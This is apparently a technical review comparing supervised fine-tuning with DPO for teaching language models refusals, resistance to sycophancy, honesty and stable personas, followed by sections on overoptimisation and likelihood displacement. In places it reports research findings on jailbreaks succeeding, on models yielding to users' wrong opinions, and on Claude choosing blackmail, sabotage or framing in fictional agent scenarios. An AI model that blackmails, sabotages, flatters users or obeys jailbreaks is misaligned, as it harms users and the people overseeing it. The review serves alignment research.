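Some behaviours are easy to show in an example, while others are easier to define by contrasting them with a tempting mistake. The table gives an invented pair for each kind.

| Behaviour | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | Write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank password | I can't help with that, but I can explain how to spot such emails | A finished scam email |
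| Admitting ignorance | When was this little-known bridge built? | I'm not sure | 1874, which is a wrong guess |

The refusal shows almost everything the model has to learn. A few hundred similar demonstrations could teach it, and the scam email adds little.

When a model is asked for a date, "I'm not sure" is a good answer only if the model can't reliably supply it. Otherwise, the same answer belongs in the rejected column. SFT demonstrations can include both kinds of question, but only DPO can mark "I'm not sure" as wrong. One would therefore expect SFT to be enough for plain refusals and DPO to help more with admitting ignorance. Refusals also need a contrast between preferred and rejected answers when a harmless request looks like a harmful one.

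### Refusing harmful requests in disguise

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who never says no. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected between 830 and 1,330 examples per model in which the model refused a plain request but answered the same request in a jailbreak prompt. For SFT, they trained the model to respond to the jailbreak prompt with its own refusal of the plain request. For DPO, they used that same refusal as the chosen response and the harmful answer as the rejected one.

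The table averages their results over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Jailbreaks that worked: before | SFT | DPO | Harmless requests answered: before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47 | 9 | 12 | 83 | 80 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58 | 10 | 8 | 84 | 81 | 81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 | 27 | 22 | 94 | 89 | 89 |
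| Gemma 3 27B | 66 | 15 | 10 | 95 | 91 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 6 | 6 | 94 | 76 | 74 |

About a thousand demonstrations produced most of the drop in the success rate of jailbreaks. The rejected responses lowered it by at most five more points, and on the smallest model they didn't help at all. The two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 prompts, so most of the differences between SFT and DPO in the last columns could be chance. The ten-point gap on Gemma 3 27B is less likely to be chance, because SFT did better on both sets.

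The training data contained no harmless requests, so neither method had examples of when not to refuse. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests would reduce unnecessary refusals. They selected one run per method using a single score that balances safety against helpfulness. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, other SFT runs blocked fewer jailbreaks but answered more harmless requests, so part of the difference between the methods may come from this selection.

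### Resisting the user's opinion

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong. Irpan and colleagues tested it with multiple-choice questions in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. The chosen response was the model's own answer to the question without that remark, and the rejected response was its answer with the remark included. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong suggestion on questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test that was not used for training.

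| Model | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 73.0% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about one point, so these differences are real for the selected runs. They contradict the expectation that contrast helps most when there is a tempting wrong answer. DPO even made Gemini 2.5 Flash more sycophantic than it was before training.

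One possible reason for the result on Gemini 2.5 Flash is that a model which already resists most suggestions produces few informative pairs. If it gives the same answer with and without the user's suggestion, the chosen and rejected responses differ only in wording, and DPO trains the model on that difference. SFT avoids this problem because repeating a correct answer does little harm. The experiment did not test this explanation.

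Neither method changed accuracy on the ordinary MMLU questions by more than two points. However, SFT on older answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. The source of the demonstrations therefore affected general ability much more than the choice between SFT and DPO.

### Admitting ignorance and making fewer false claims

An earlier experiment on honesty favoured DPO. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, asked Llama-2-7b-chat each question from a trivia dataset ten times and counted it as known only if all ten answers were correct. They compared SFT on all the questions with SFT on half of them followed by DPO on the other half. In the DPO pairs, a fixed sentence admitting ignorance was the chosen response to unknown questions and the rejected response to known ones.

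SFT taught the model to decline most questions it couldn't answer, but also made it decline some that it could. DPO reduced these unnecessary refusals. With the best method tested, the model responded appropriately to 79% of test questions, either by answering correctly or by admitting ignorance when it didn't know the answer.

This fits the idea that contrast helps a model learn when a response is wrong. But the pairs also contained new responses from the SFT model, so DPO's advantage may come partly from on-policy data. Cheng and colleagues had to add an SFT term to the DPO loss because the model trained with DPO alone sometimes failed to reproduce the fixed sentence.

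Factual accuracy in longer answers is a different problem, since one response can contain many true and false claims. For *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. An automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia, and in each pair the biography with the larger share of supported claims became the chosen response. Ten biographies make 45 pairs per person, so the dataset could contain up to 13,320 pairs. A medical dataset of similar size had six answers to each of 900 questions. The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct for people and medical conditions held out from training.

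| Model | Biographies, SFT | Biographies, DPO | Medical, SFT | Medical, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | 56.8 | 81.2 | 63.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 70.1 | 89.5 | 63.5 | 78.3 |

False claims in Llama-1's biographies fell from an average of 12.2 to 3.8, while correct claims rose from 13.8 to 14.8, so the gain in accuracy did not come just from saying less. Human fact-checkers found a similar improvement, from 58% to 85% correct. The style suffered somewhat, as GPT-4 rated the DPO model's text less conversational in 31 of 40 cases.

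But this comparison is unfair to SFT, because Tian and colleagues trained the SFT model on all the sampled responses, including the least accurate, and then started DPO from that model. The missing control is SFT on only the most accurate biography of each person. The results show that DPO improves factual accuracy after SFT, and that it can do so without human labels. Without the control, they don't show that DPO makes better use of the same accurate biographies than SFT would.

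### Suppressing toxic language

There is no SFT control for toxicity either. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The chosen response was GPT-2 medium's own most likely continuation, and the rejected response was one they had steered towards abuse. DPO stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 21.7 to 23.3, meaning the model became slightly worse at predicting it.

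SFT on these chosen responses would probably have achieved little, because GPT-2 already wrote them. The pairs therefore suit DPO well, but they don't show how DPO would compare with SFT on carefully written replies to abusive prompts.

Lee and colleagues also found that DPO left the weights that promote toxic words almost unchanged, but trained the model to activate them less. They could reverse this effect by making the weights easier to activate again. The study had no SFT model to examine in the same way, so we can't tell whether this weakness is specific to DPO or common to any light fine-tuning.

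### Keeping a steady character

Developers often want an assistant to keep a consistent persona, such as a warm or blunt one. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of making Llama 3.1 8B express a chosen emotion. In open-ended writing, the model expressed the intended emotion 58% of the time after DPO and 74% after SFT. Prompting with instructions and a few examples did better than either, at 87%. The coherence rating fell from 4.7 out of 5 to 3.8 after DPO and to 4.3 after SFT. More DPO training had unpredictable effects.

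But the SFT and DPO results came from different datasets. The SFT model was trained for 2,048 steps on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, and the DPO model for 128 steps on user-written text labelled by emotion. Each figure is the best the team found for that method in a large search, so the results suggest that DPO is harder to get working for this purpose, but they don't show that a model learns emotion less efficiently from preference pairs than from demonstrations.

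Personality results also depend on the test. For *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built 100,000 short dialogues in which each scene has one response high in a personality trait and one low in it. SFT and DPO on this dataset both shaped the model's personality more strongly than prompting did, as measured by two standard questionnaires. Banayeeanzade and colleagues likewise found that both methods did well on a questionnaire, but poorly when the researchers assessed the model's responses to situations and its writing style. Choosing the right option on a questionnaire is much easier than behaving consistently, so questionnaires alone probably make both methods look better than they are.

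In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used DPO before SFT, the reverse of the usual order. They trained three instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 11 personas. For DPO, a stronger model wrote the chosen responses while following a written description of the persona, and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones without seeing the description. Each DPO model then produced 12,000 transcripts in which it described its own character or talked to itself, which the team used for SFT.

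To test how firmly the models held their new character, the team inserted a bland reply from the original model into a conversation and asked for more. A classifier then predicted the persona from the next response. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages. The other two models improved from 0.66 to 0.86 and from 0.84 to 0.95. A model judge also rated the two-stage response more coherent than the DPO-only one in 75% to 88% of comparisons.

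The gain from the second stage shows that SFT on a model's own reflections can strengthen a character that DPO has introduced. Maiya and colleagues did not test SFT without DPO, so the result doesn't show that DPO has to come first. The second stage also added 12,000 training examples, and another round of DPO might have helped at least as much.

They report little effect on general ability except with a deliberately harmful persona. Most benchmark scores support this, but Qwen 2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both benign personas they tested, a drop several times the margin of error.

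### Carrying a behaviour to new situations

A model can learn a behaviour on prompts like those in its training data and still fail on different ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* by training on one domain and evaluating on another. The table shows how often a judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B's summaries to human ones.

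| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT on news summaries by a larger model | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| SFT, then DPO, on news summaries by a larger model | 95.8% | 78.5% |

DPO's win rate dropped by 32 points from Reddit to news, compared with 24 for SFT, and Karouzos and colleagues therefore describe DPO as overspecialised. DPO lost more because it had gained more on Reddit. It still did 22 points better than SFT on news, although it had also received more training. A developer who can't get news data would therefore prefer the DPO model.

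Good examples from the new domain helped more than DPO, and few were needed. SFT on a tenth of the larger model's news summaries gave a win rate of 83.7%, no worse than SFT on all of them. However, training on the larger model's summaries made the output less varied. On a scale where higher scores mean more varied meanings, summaries sampled for the same text scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.24 after DPO, and below 0.1 after offline training on the larger model's summaries.

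Their safety experiment trained models on requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence. After SFT, between 39% and 42% of responses to requests about violence were safe, compared with 33% for the untrained Llama and 48% for the untrained OLMo 3 7B. OLMo did much better after SFT on both topics and DPO on the cybercrime pairs, with 83% safe responses on cybercrime and 66% on violence. Some Llama runs with the same training stayed in the low 40% range.

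Refusals learned through SFT can transfer to other topics. The labels record only which of two responses is safer, so a chosen response may still be harmful, and SFT imitates it anyway. But when a larger model wrote the responses to the violent requests, SFT on them made OLMo safe on 95.6% of those requests and on 99.8% of the cybercrime requests, which this training did not cover. DPO on the same data then undid part of the improvement.

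*Metis-SPECS* (2025) compared SFT and DPO, using equal amounts of data to teach a multimodal model a particular format for its reasoning. The model learned the format more slowly with DPO but did better when the test required a different one, and adding an SFT term to the DPO loss gave the best results. This is also some evidence for DPO, but only weak evidence about honesty or refusals, which are very different from reasoning formats.

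### Teaching the reasons for a behaviour

Experiments at Anthropic suggest that the content of demonstrations can matter more for generalisation than their number. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on different datasets, using SFT in each case:

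| SFT data | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Acting well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Demonstrations of good behaviour alone helped only slightly, even though the scenarios closely resembled the test. Demonstrations that also explained the reasons for the behaviour were far more effective. The advice data was the most efficient, matching the larger set's result with 1/28 of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma in those conversations and the model took no action itself. This result depended on the quality of the advice. The rate of unethical choices rose to 19% when the team left out a final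 step in which Claude rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour.

The model trained on advice also had the best overall result in a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

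Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories and documents about well-behaved AI, and used reinforcement learning, but they didn't use DPO, so their results can't show whether SFT or DPO works better. The results do show that two SFT datasets of about the same size can differ fivefold in the failures that remain after training, so an experiment with poor demonstrations could greatly underestimate SFT. They also suggest a direct test of DPO, in which the chosen responses explain the ethical reasons and the rejected responses are equally well-behaved but give no reasons.

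The starting model can change the outcome too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could generalise to different values, depending on which documents they had seen. A comparison of SFT and DPO on one starting model may therefore not hold for another, even with the same examples.

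## Overoptimisation and training stability

During DPO training, the loss usually keeps falling, but the quality of the model's responses may rise and then drop, sometimes below its starting level. This overoptimisation first became familiar in RLHF, where the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. It also happens in DPO, even though DPO trains no separate reward model and generates no responses during training. DPO's results therefore depend on when training stops as well as on how many preference pairs it uses.

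### Why DPO can overoptimise without a separate reward model

The DPO loss depends only on the margins of the pairs in the dataset. A set of 92,000 pairs has 92,000 margins, far too few to determine the probability of every response a model could write. A policy can therefore minimise the loss and still behave arbitrarily outside the dataset, as Kim and colleagues proved.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al.) shows that conflicting labels can also shift probability to responses outside the training data. If two labellers disagree about which of two responses is better, the loss can be lowest when the model gives each of them a probability of 1% and gives 98% to a third response that nobody has compared, however bad it is. In RLHF, a reward model's error about an unseen response does harm only if the policy produces that response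 during training. In DPO, the same network defines both the implicit reward and the policy, so an error in the reward for an unseen response is also an error in the probability of generating it.

An experiment on where probability goes during training used a toy language with three steps and three options at each step. A small recurrent network was trained with SFT on three sequences and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and the hinge loss of SLiC-HF all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and repeated DPO runs distributed it differently. One pair is extremely little data, but real datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

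SFT constrains the model more than DPO does on prompts in the training set, because raising the probability of the demonstrations lowers the total probability of all other responses. An SFT model can still memorise its examples and do badly on new prompts, but its errors on training prompts tend to resemble the demonstrations.

### The rise and fall of the win rate

Rafailov and colleagues were the first to systematically measure overoptimisation in DPO and related methods. They took Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned with SFT on Reddit summaries, and trained them for one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. They trained each model with three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF's hinge) and seven values of $\beta$, for 63 combinations in total. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

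With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The smallest model moved furthest at a given $\beta$, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model was more robust, and its win rate hardly fell with IPO. Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern on a dialogue dataset with DPO and the hinge loss, so the effect isn't specific to Pythia or to summaries.

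They fitted the results with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had used for RLHF in 2023:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)}$$

In the RLHF work, $R$ is the gain in true reward over the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues used the win rate instead. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between settings, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $R$ is a gain, a policy at half the best distance gets 85% of the greatest gain, and one at twice the best distance gets 61%. At 2.7 times the best distance, the gain is zero. By this formula, stopping at half the best distance therefore loses less reward than continuing to twice the best distance.

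The formula had about half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the formula itself.

Loosely constrained runs peaked about a quarter of the way through their single pass over the data, after about 23,000 pairs. With batches of 128 pairs, that is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. These runs therefore began to decline soon after the learning rate reached its full value, and a lower rate might have delayed the peak. The exact timing is uncertain because each run was evaluated at only a few checkpoints, and 256 prompts give a margin of error of about six points.

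Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted which models wrote better summaries. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Ranking two existing responses correctly is a different skill from writing a good one, and the decline is in the quality of the responses the model writes.

### Consequences for claims about sample efficiency

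A curve of model quality against dataset size can reflect overoptimisation as much as the value of the data, especially when the developer keeps the same settings throughout and tests only the final checkpoint. If a model is better after 23,000 pairs than after 92,000, the other 69,000 may still contain useful information, which the model might have learned with a larger $\beta$ or a lower learning rate.

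*Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)*, a blog post, illustrates this with programming problems from the LeetCode website. Starting from an SFT model that solved 21.2% of the test problems, it compares DPO and PPO on increasing shares of 30,000 pairs:

| Share of pairs | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.4% | 22.6% |
| 40% | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| 60% | 22.6% | 24.2% |
| 80% | 21.5% | 25.1% |
| 100% | 19.8% | 25.8% |

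The post concludes that PPO is more sample-efficient. DPO's three-point drop is only about 14 of the 474 test problems, and with no repeated runs it could be due to chance. PPO's steady rise is more informative because it suggests that the later pairs still contained useful information. The post doesn't report a search over $\beta$, so the table may show the limits of one DPO configuration rather than those of the method.

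### How stable DPO is compared with SFT

DPO's inventors presented it in 2023 as a stable alternative to reinforcement learning. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* repeats that it tends to be more stable than PPO. Later experiments don't refute that comparison but show that DPO needs more careful tuning than "stable" suggests.

Mahadik and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison with SFT, having tuned both stages on the same Qwen3 models. They tried five learning rates for SFT and found that their usual one lay in a stable range, although the highest rate consistently lowered scores. At 4 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst DPO settings was larger than DPO's whole improvement over SFT. These results suggest that reusing someone else's SFT settings is safer than reusing their DPO settings, but they don't show how many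 times more sensitive DPO is, because the two searches covered different ranges and SFT has no $\beta$.

The best DPO settings also depended on the test. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ gave the best average on benchmarks with fixed answers, but chat quality was best at $4\times10^{-7}$.

Some tasks are much less sensitive to the learning rate and $\beta$. Feng and Yang found only modest differences between values of either when they trained GPT-2 to recognise paraphrases, a task in which probability could not shift to an unseen response. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to judge legal answers. The model's accuracy was 70.1% with $\beta = 0.01$ and 71.8% with 0.05, and highest with 0.1. This again tests judging rather than writing, so it could miss the kind of decline that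 Rafailov and colleagues found.

The effect of extra passes through the data varies in the same way. The legal model improved from one pass to three and lost only half a point with a fourth. But in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) found that a 1-billion-parameter DPO model's win rate on Reddit summaries fell from 55.8% after one pass to 38.0% after four.

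Results vary less across random seeds when the training settings are good. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to describe internal activations in words, and DPO's gain over SFT was much larger than its variation across five seeds. The legal model's accuracy varied by about 0.6 points across three seeds. On summaries, Huang and colleagues report a standard error over three seeds of 2.1 points at an ordinary $\beta$ and 3.9 points at one ten times smaller, where the model was already degrading. A single DPO run is therefore weak evidence for a difference of two or three points in win rate.

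Label noise should in theory hurt DPO more than SFT. If a label is wrong, SFT on chosen responses trains the model to imitate the worse response. DPO does this too, but it also lowers the probability of the better response and often gives mislabelled pairs a high weight. The *Technical Survey* cites work in which DPO overfitted noisy datasets.

Some indirect evidence suggests that moderate label noise is tolerable. Geng and colleagues' labels, based on model size, disagreed with GPT-4o's on about a fifth of the pairs, yet training on either set gave nearly the same average score. The disagreements were probably mostly on pairs whose two responses were similar in quality, where a wrong label does little harm. A proper test would reverse a known share of labels at random and train both methods on the result.

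### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality falls, but the loss doesn't show when to stop. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. With DPO, the win rate against the starting model rose during the first few passes over the data and then fell sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was not the best one, and higher losses tended to go with higher win rates.

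Early stopping seems feasible from their own figures, although they rule it out on the grounds that developers cannot monitor win rates during training. Generating and judging responses to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts took about half an hour on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours for one pass of DPO training on the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer could test several checkpoints this way, provided that the final evaluation uses different prompts. Mahadik and colleagues also found that the first 20% to 30% of training was often enough to tell good settings from bad ones, so a developer can abandon poor runs early.

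### A fixed target and an added SFT term

In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, IPO's fixed target reduced overoptimisation and kept the policy closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$. This is partly because the squared loss restrains the policy more strongly at a given $\beta$. But the target applies only to the pairs in the dataset, and in the toy language, IPO moved probability to unseen sequences as DPO did.

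An SFT term deals with unseen responses more directly. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) adds a small multiple of the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. Raising the chosen response's probability leaves less probability for all other responses, including those nobody compared. Changing $\beta$ cannot do this because it only rescales each pair's gradient, while the SFT term changes the gradient's direction.

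They derive the extra term from a cautious version of RLHF, which trains the policy to do well under the least favourable of the reward functions that fit the pairs reasonably well. Under certain conditions, this problem reduces to DPO plus SFT. The trained policy's shortfall relative to any policy that the data cover well then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs, even if the data cover other policies badly.

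One condition of the guarantee is roughly that, for any blend of two reward functions in the class, the class contains a third that does at least as well. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but Huang and colleagues argue that large language models do not, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. They also construct an example in which DPO with an SFT term fails without the condition.

The measured benefit of adding an SFT term to DPO is small. Liu and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-4 preferred the version with the SFT term to ordinary DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons. Each percentage comes from 150 prompts and has a margin of error of about eight points. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. The term adds little computation and did no visible harm, but these results don't establish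 that it prevents overoptimisation.

### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang and colleagues trace overoptimisation to the KL penalty, which is too lenient when a policy makes a rare response common. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

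In the loss, this replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The change takes one line of code, plus a limit on extreme margins. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty allows the best policy to multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000, compared with about 11 under the new term.

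One of Huang and colleagues' examples shows why this matters. A reference model gives a safe response a probability of 50% and two rare responses 0.5% each. The rest goes to a worthless response. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, but 100 pairs written by the model have about a 13% chance of containing neither. The data then cannot show which is which. If training settles on the wrong one, the best policies under that mistaken reward are these:

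| Policy | Safe response | Wrong rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared version, $\beta = 0.1$ | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO assigns high probability to a response about which it has no information, and it performs worse than the reference model. A larger $\beta$ limits this effect but leaves more probability on the worthless common response.

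Under the general guarantee, the number of pairs needed to come within $\epsilon$ of a given policy grows as $C/\epsilon^2$, where $C$ is that policy's average ratio. Ordinary DPO has no such guarantee unless the data cover every policy it might learn. The general guarantee doesn't need the blending condition that Liu and colleagues' result requires, but it assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent the best solution. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities that are unknown in advance. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to a version of DPO that also uses ratings of the responses.

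Huang and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes | DPO | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
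| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

The chi-squared version is far less sensitive to poor settings, though it also lost about eight points after four passes at the larger $\beta$. The two methods perform equally well at their best settings. At the same $\beta$, the chi-squared version stays much closer to the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ would give DPO some of the same robustness. The chi-squared version may add little for developers who can tune DPO, but it could help a lot if they have to guess the settings.

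### Ensembles and other recent remedies

Public preference datasets usually contain responses from other models, which violates the chi-squared guarantee's assumption that responses come from the reference model. In a simulation by Barla and colleagues, the best response made up 93% of the data but had a probability of only 0.025% under the reference model. The chi-squared method treated it as uncertain and avoided it, despite plenty of evidence for it in the data.

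Their alternative, PEPO, measures uncertainty by how much LoRA adapters trained on different data disagree. It divides the pairs into two or more subsets and trains an adapter on each with a slightly more conservative DPO loss. To generate text, it takes the lowest probability that any adapter gives each option and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one adapter gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and another gives them 60%, 38% and 2%, the minimums are 50%, 10% and 2%. These rescale to 81%, 16% and 3%, so response C becomes very unlikely because only one adapter favoured it.

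They prove a guarantee for PEPO without knowing which models wrote the data, but only for a finite table of prompts and responses in which each probability can change independently. In practice they apply the minimum to each token, because exact sampling was far too slow. After training on UltraFeedback, the methods had these win rates against the starting models on AlpacaEval:

| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared version | DPO with SFT term |
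|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

With enough adapters, PEPO's win rate also levelled off during long training instead of falling. But each result comes from one training seed and from the training pass that scored best on the test itself. The comparison also puts the SFT term at a disadvantage, because Barla and colleagues applied it to both rejected and chosen responses, whereas Liu and colleagues had used only the chosen ones. PEPO has practical drawbacks too, since every adapter has to process each token and the result is not a single model that a developer can train further.

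Other proposals change what DPO restrains or how it weights the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the loss by an importance ratio, a standard correction for learning about one distribution from samples of another. This addresses the policy's drift from the reference model, but no weighting can supply information about responses missing from the dataset.

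*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) compared the weights of models after SFT and after DPO. DPO made neurons more redundant, and the resulting model could give long, repetitive answers to simple questions. The proposed remedy limits changes in the weights as well as in the output probabilities. The comparison is direct evidence of a difference between DPO and SFT, but it doesn't show that redundancy causes the decline in quality.

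Developers can also refresh the reference model during training, as in the trust-region method that Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024. Barla and colleagues describe this, along with length normalisation and bounded losses, as a heuristic that sometimes works but has no guarantee. Refreshing the reference resets every margin to zero and every pair's weight to one half. This can keep each stage of training close to the last, but it lets the model drift further from the original SFT model, as in iterative DPO. If the pairs stay the same, the new reference also adds no information about responses that nobody has compared.

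## Why DPO can make good answers less likely

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response and raise that of other responses, even as the loss falls as intended. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is often harmless because the responses that gain probability are just as good. But in one of their experiments, training on preference pairs meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests cut its refusal rate by more than half.

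### A lower loss and a less probable answer

Take the pair from the earlier worked example, again with $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose that training leads here instead:

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −45 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Rejected | −38 | −55 | −17 | −1.7 |

The margin is $-0.5 - (-1.7) = 1.2$, so the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.263. This is lower than the 0.513 in the earlier example, where the chosen response became more probable. Here the chosen response has become $e^5$, or about 148, times less probable, but the loss still falls because the rejected response's probability has fallen much further.

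This change raises the SFT loss on the chosen response from 40 to 45, so gradient descent on that loss would instead make the response more likely.

A 148-fold drop in probability may be less serious than it sounds. For a 50-token response, it corresponds to making each token about 10% less probable. The two responses also had very little probability to lose, about $4 \times 10^{-17}$ in total at the start. The drop matters because the network uses the same weights for all responses, so whatever makes these two less likely also makes thousands of similar ones less likely, and their combined probability can be large.

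### Why the two responses move together

The DPO gradient raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one with equal weight. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, and let $c$ be the weight. For a small training step on one pair, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } c\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\right) \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } c\left(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

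The first term for the chosen response is the upward push it would get from SFT. The second is a side effect of pushing down the rejected response, and it is negative whenever the two responses' gradients point in broadly similar directions. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives these formulas for a wide class of losses and finds that the gradients usually do point in broadly similar directions.

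Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their inner product is then 1.2. With $c = 1$, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$ and that of the rejected response by $1.2 - 4 = -2.8$. Both fall, and the margin grows by 2.6. If the cosine were 0.2, the chosen response's log-probability would rise by 0.6. If the cosine were 0.6 but the lengths were swapped, both log-probabilities would rise, which is also a problem if the rejected response is dangerous. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and warns of both outcomes.

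Training on a single pair can lower the chosen response's probability only if the rejected response has the larger gradient. This is more likely when the rejected response is longer, because a response's gradient is a sum over its tokens.

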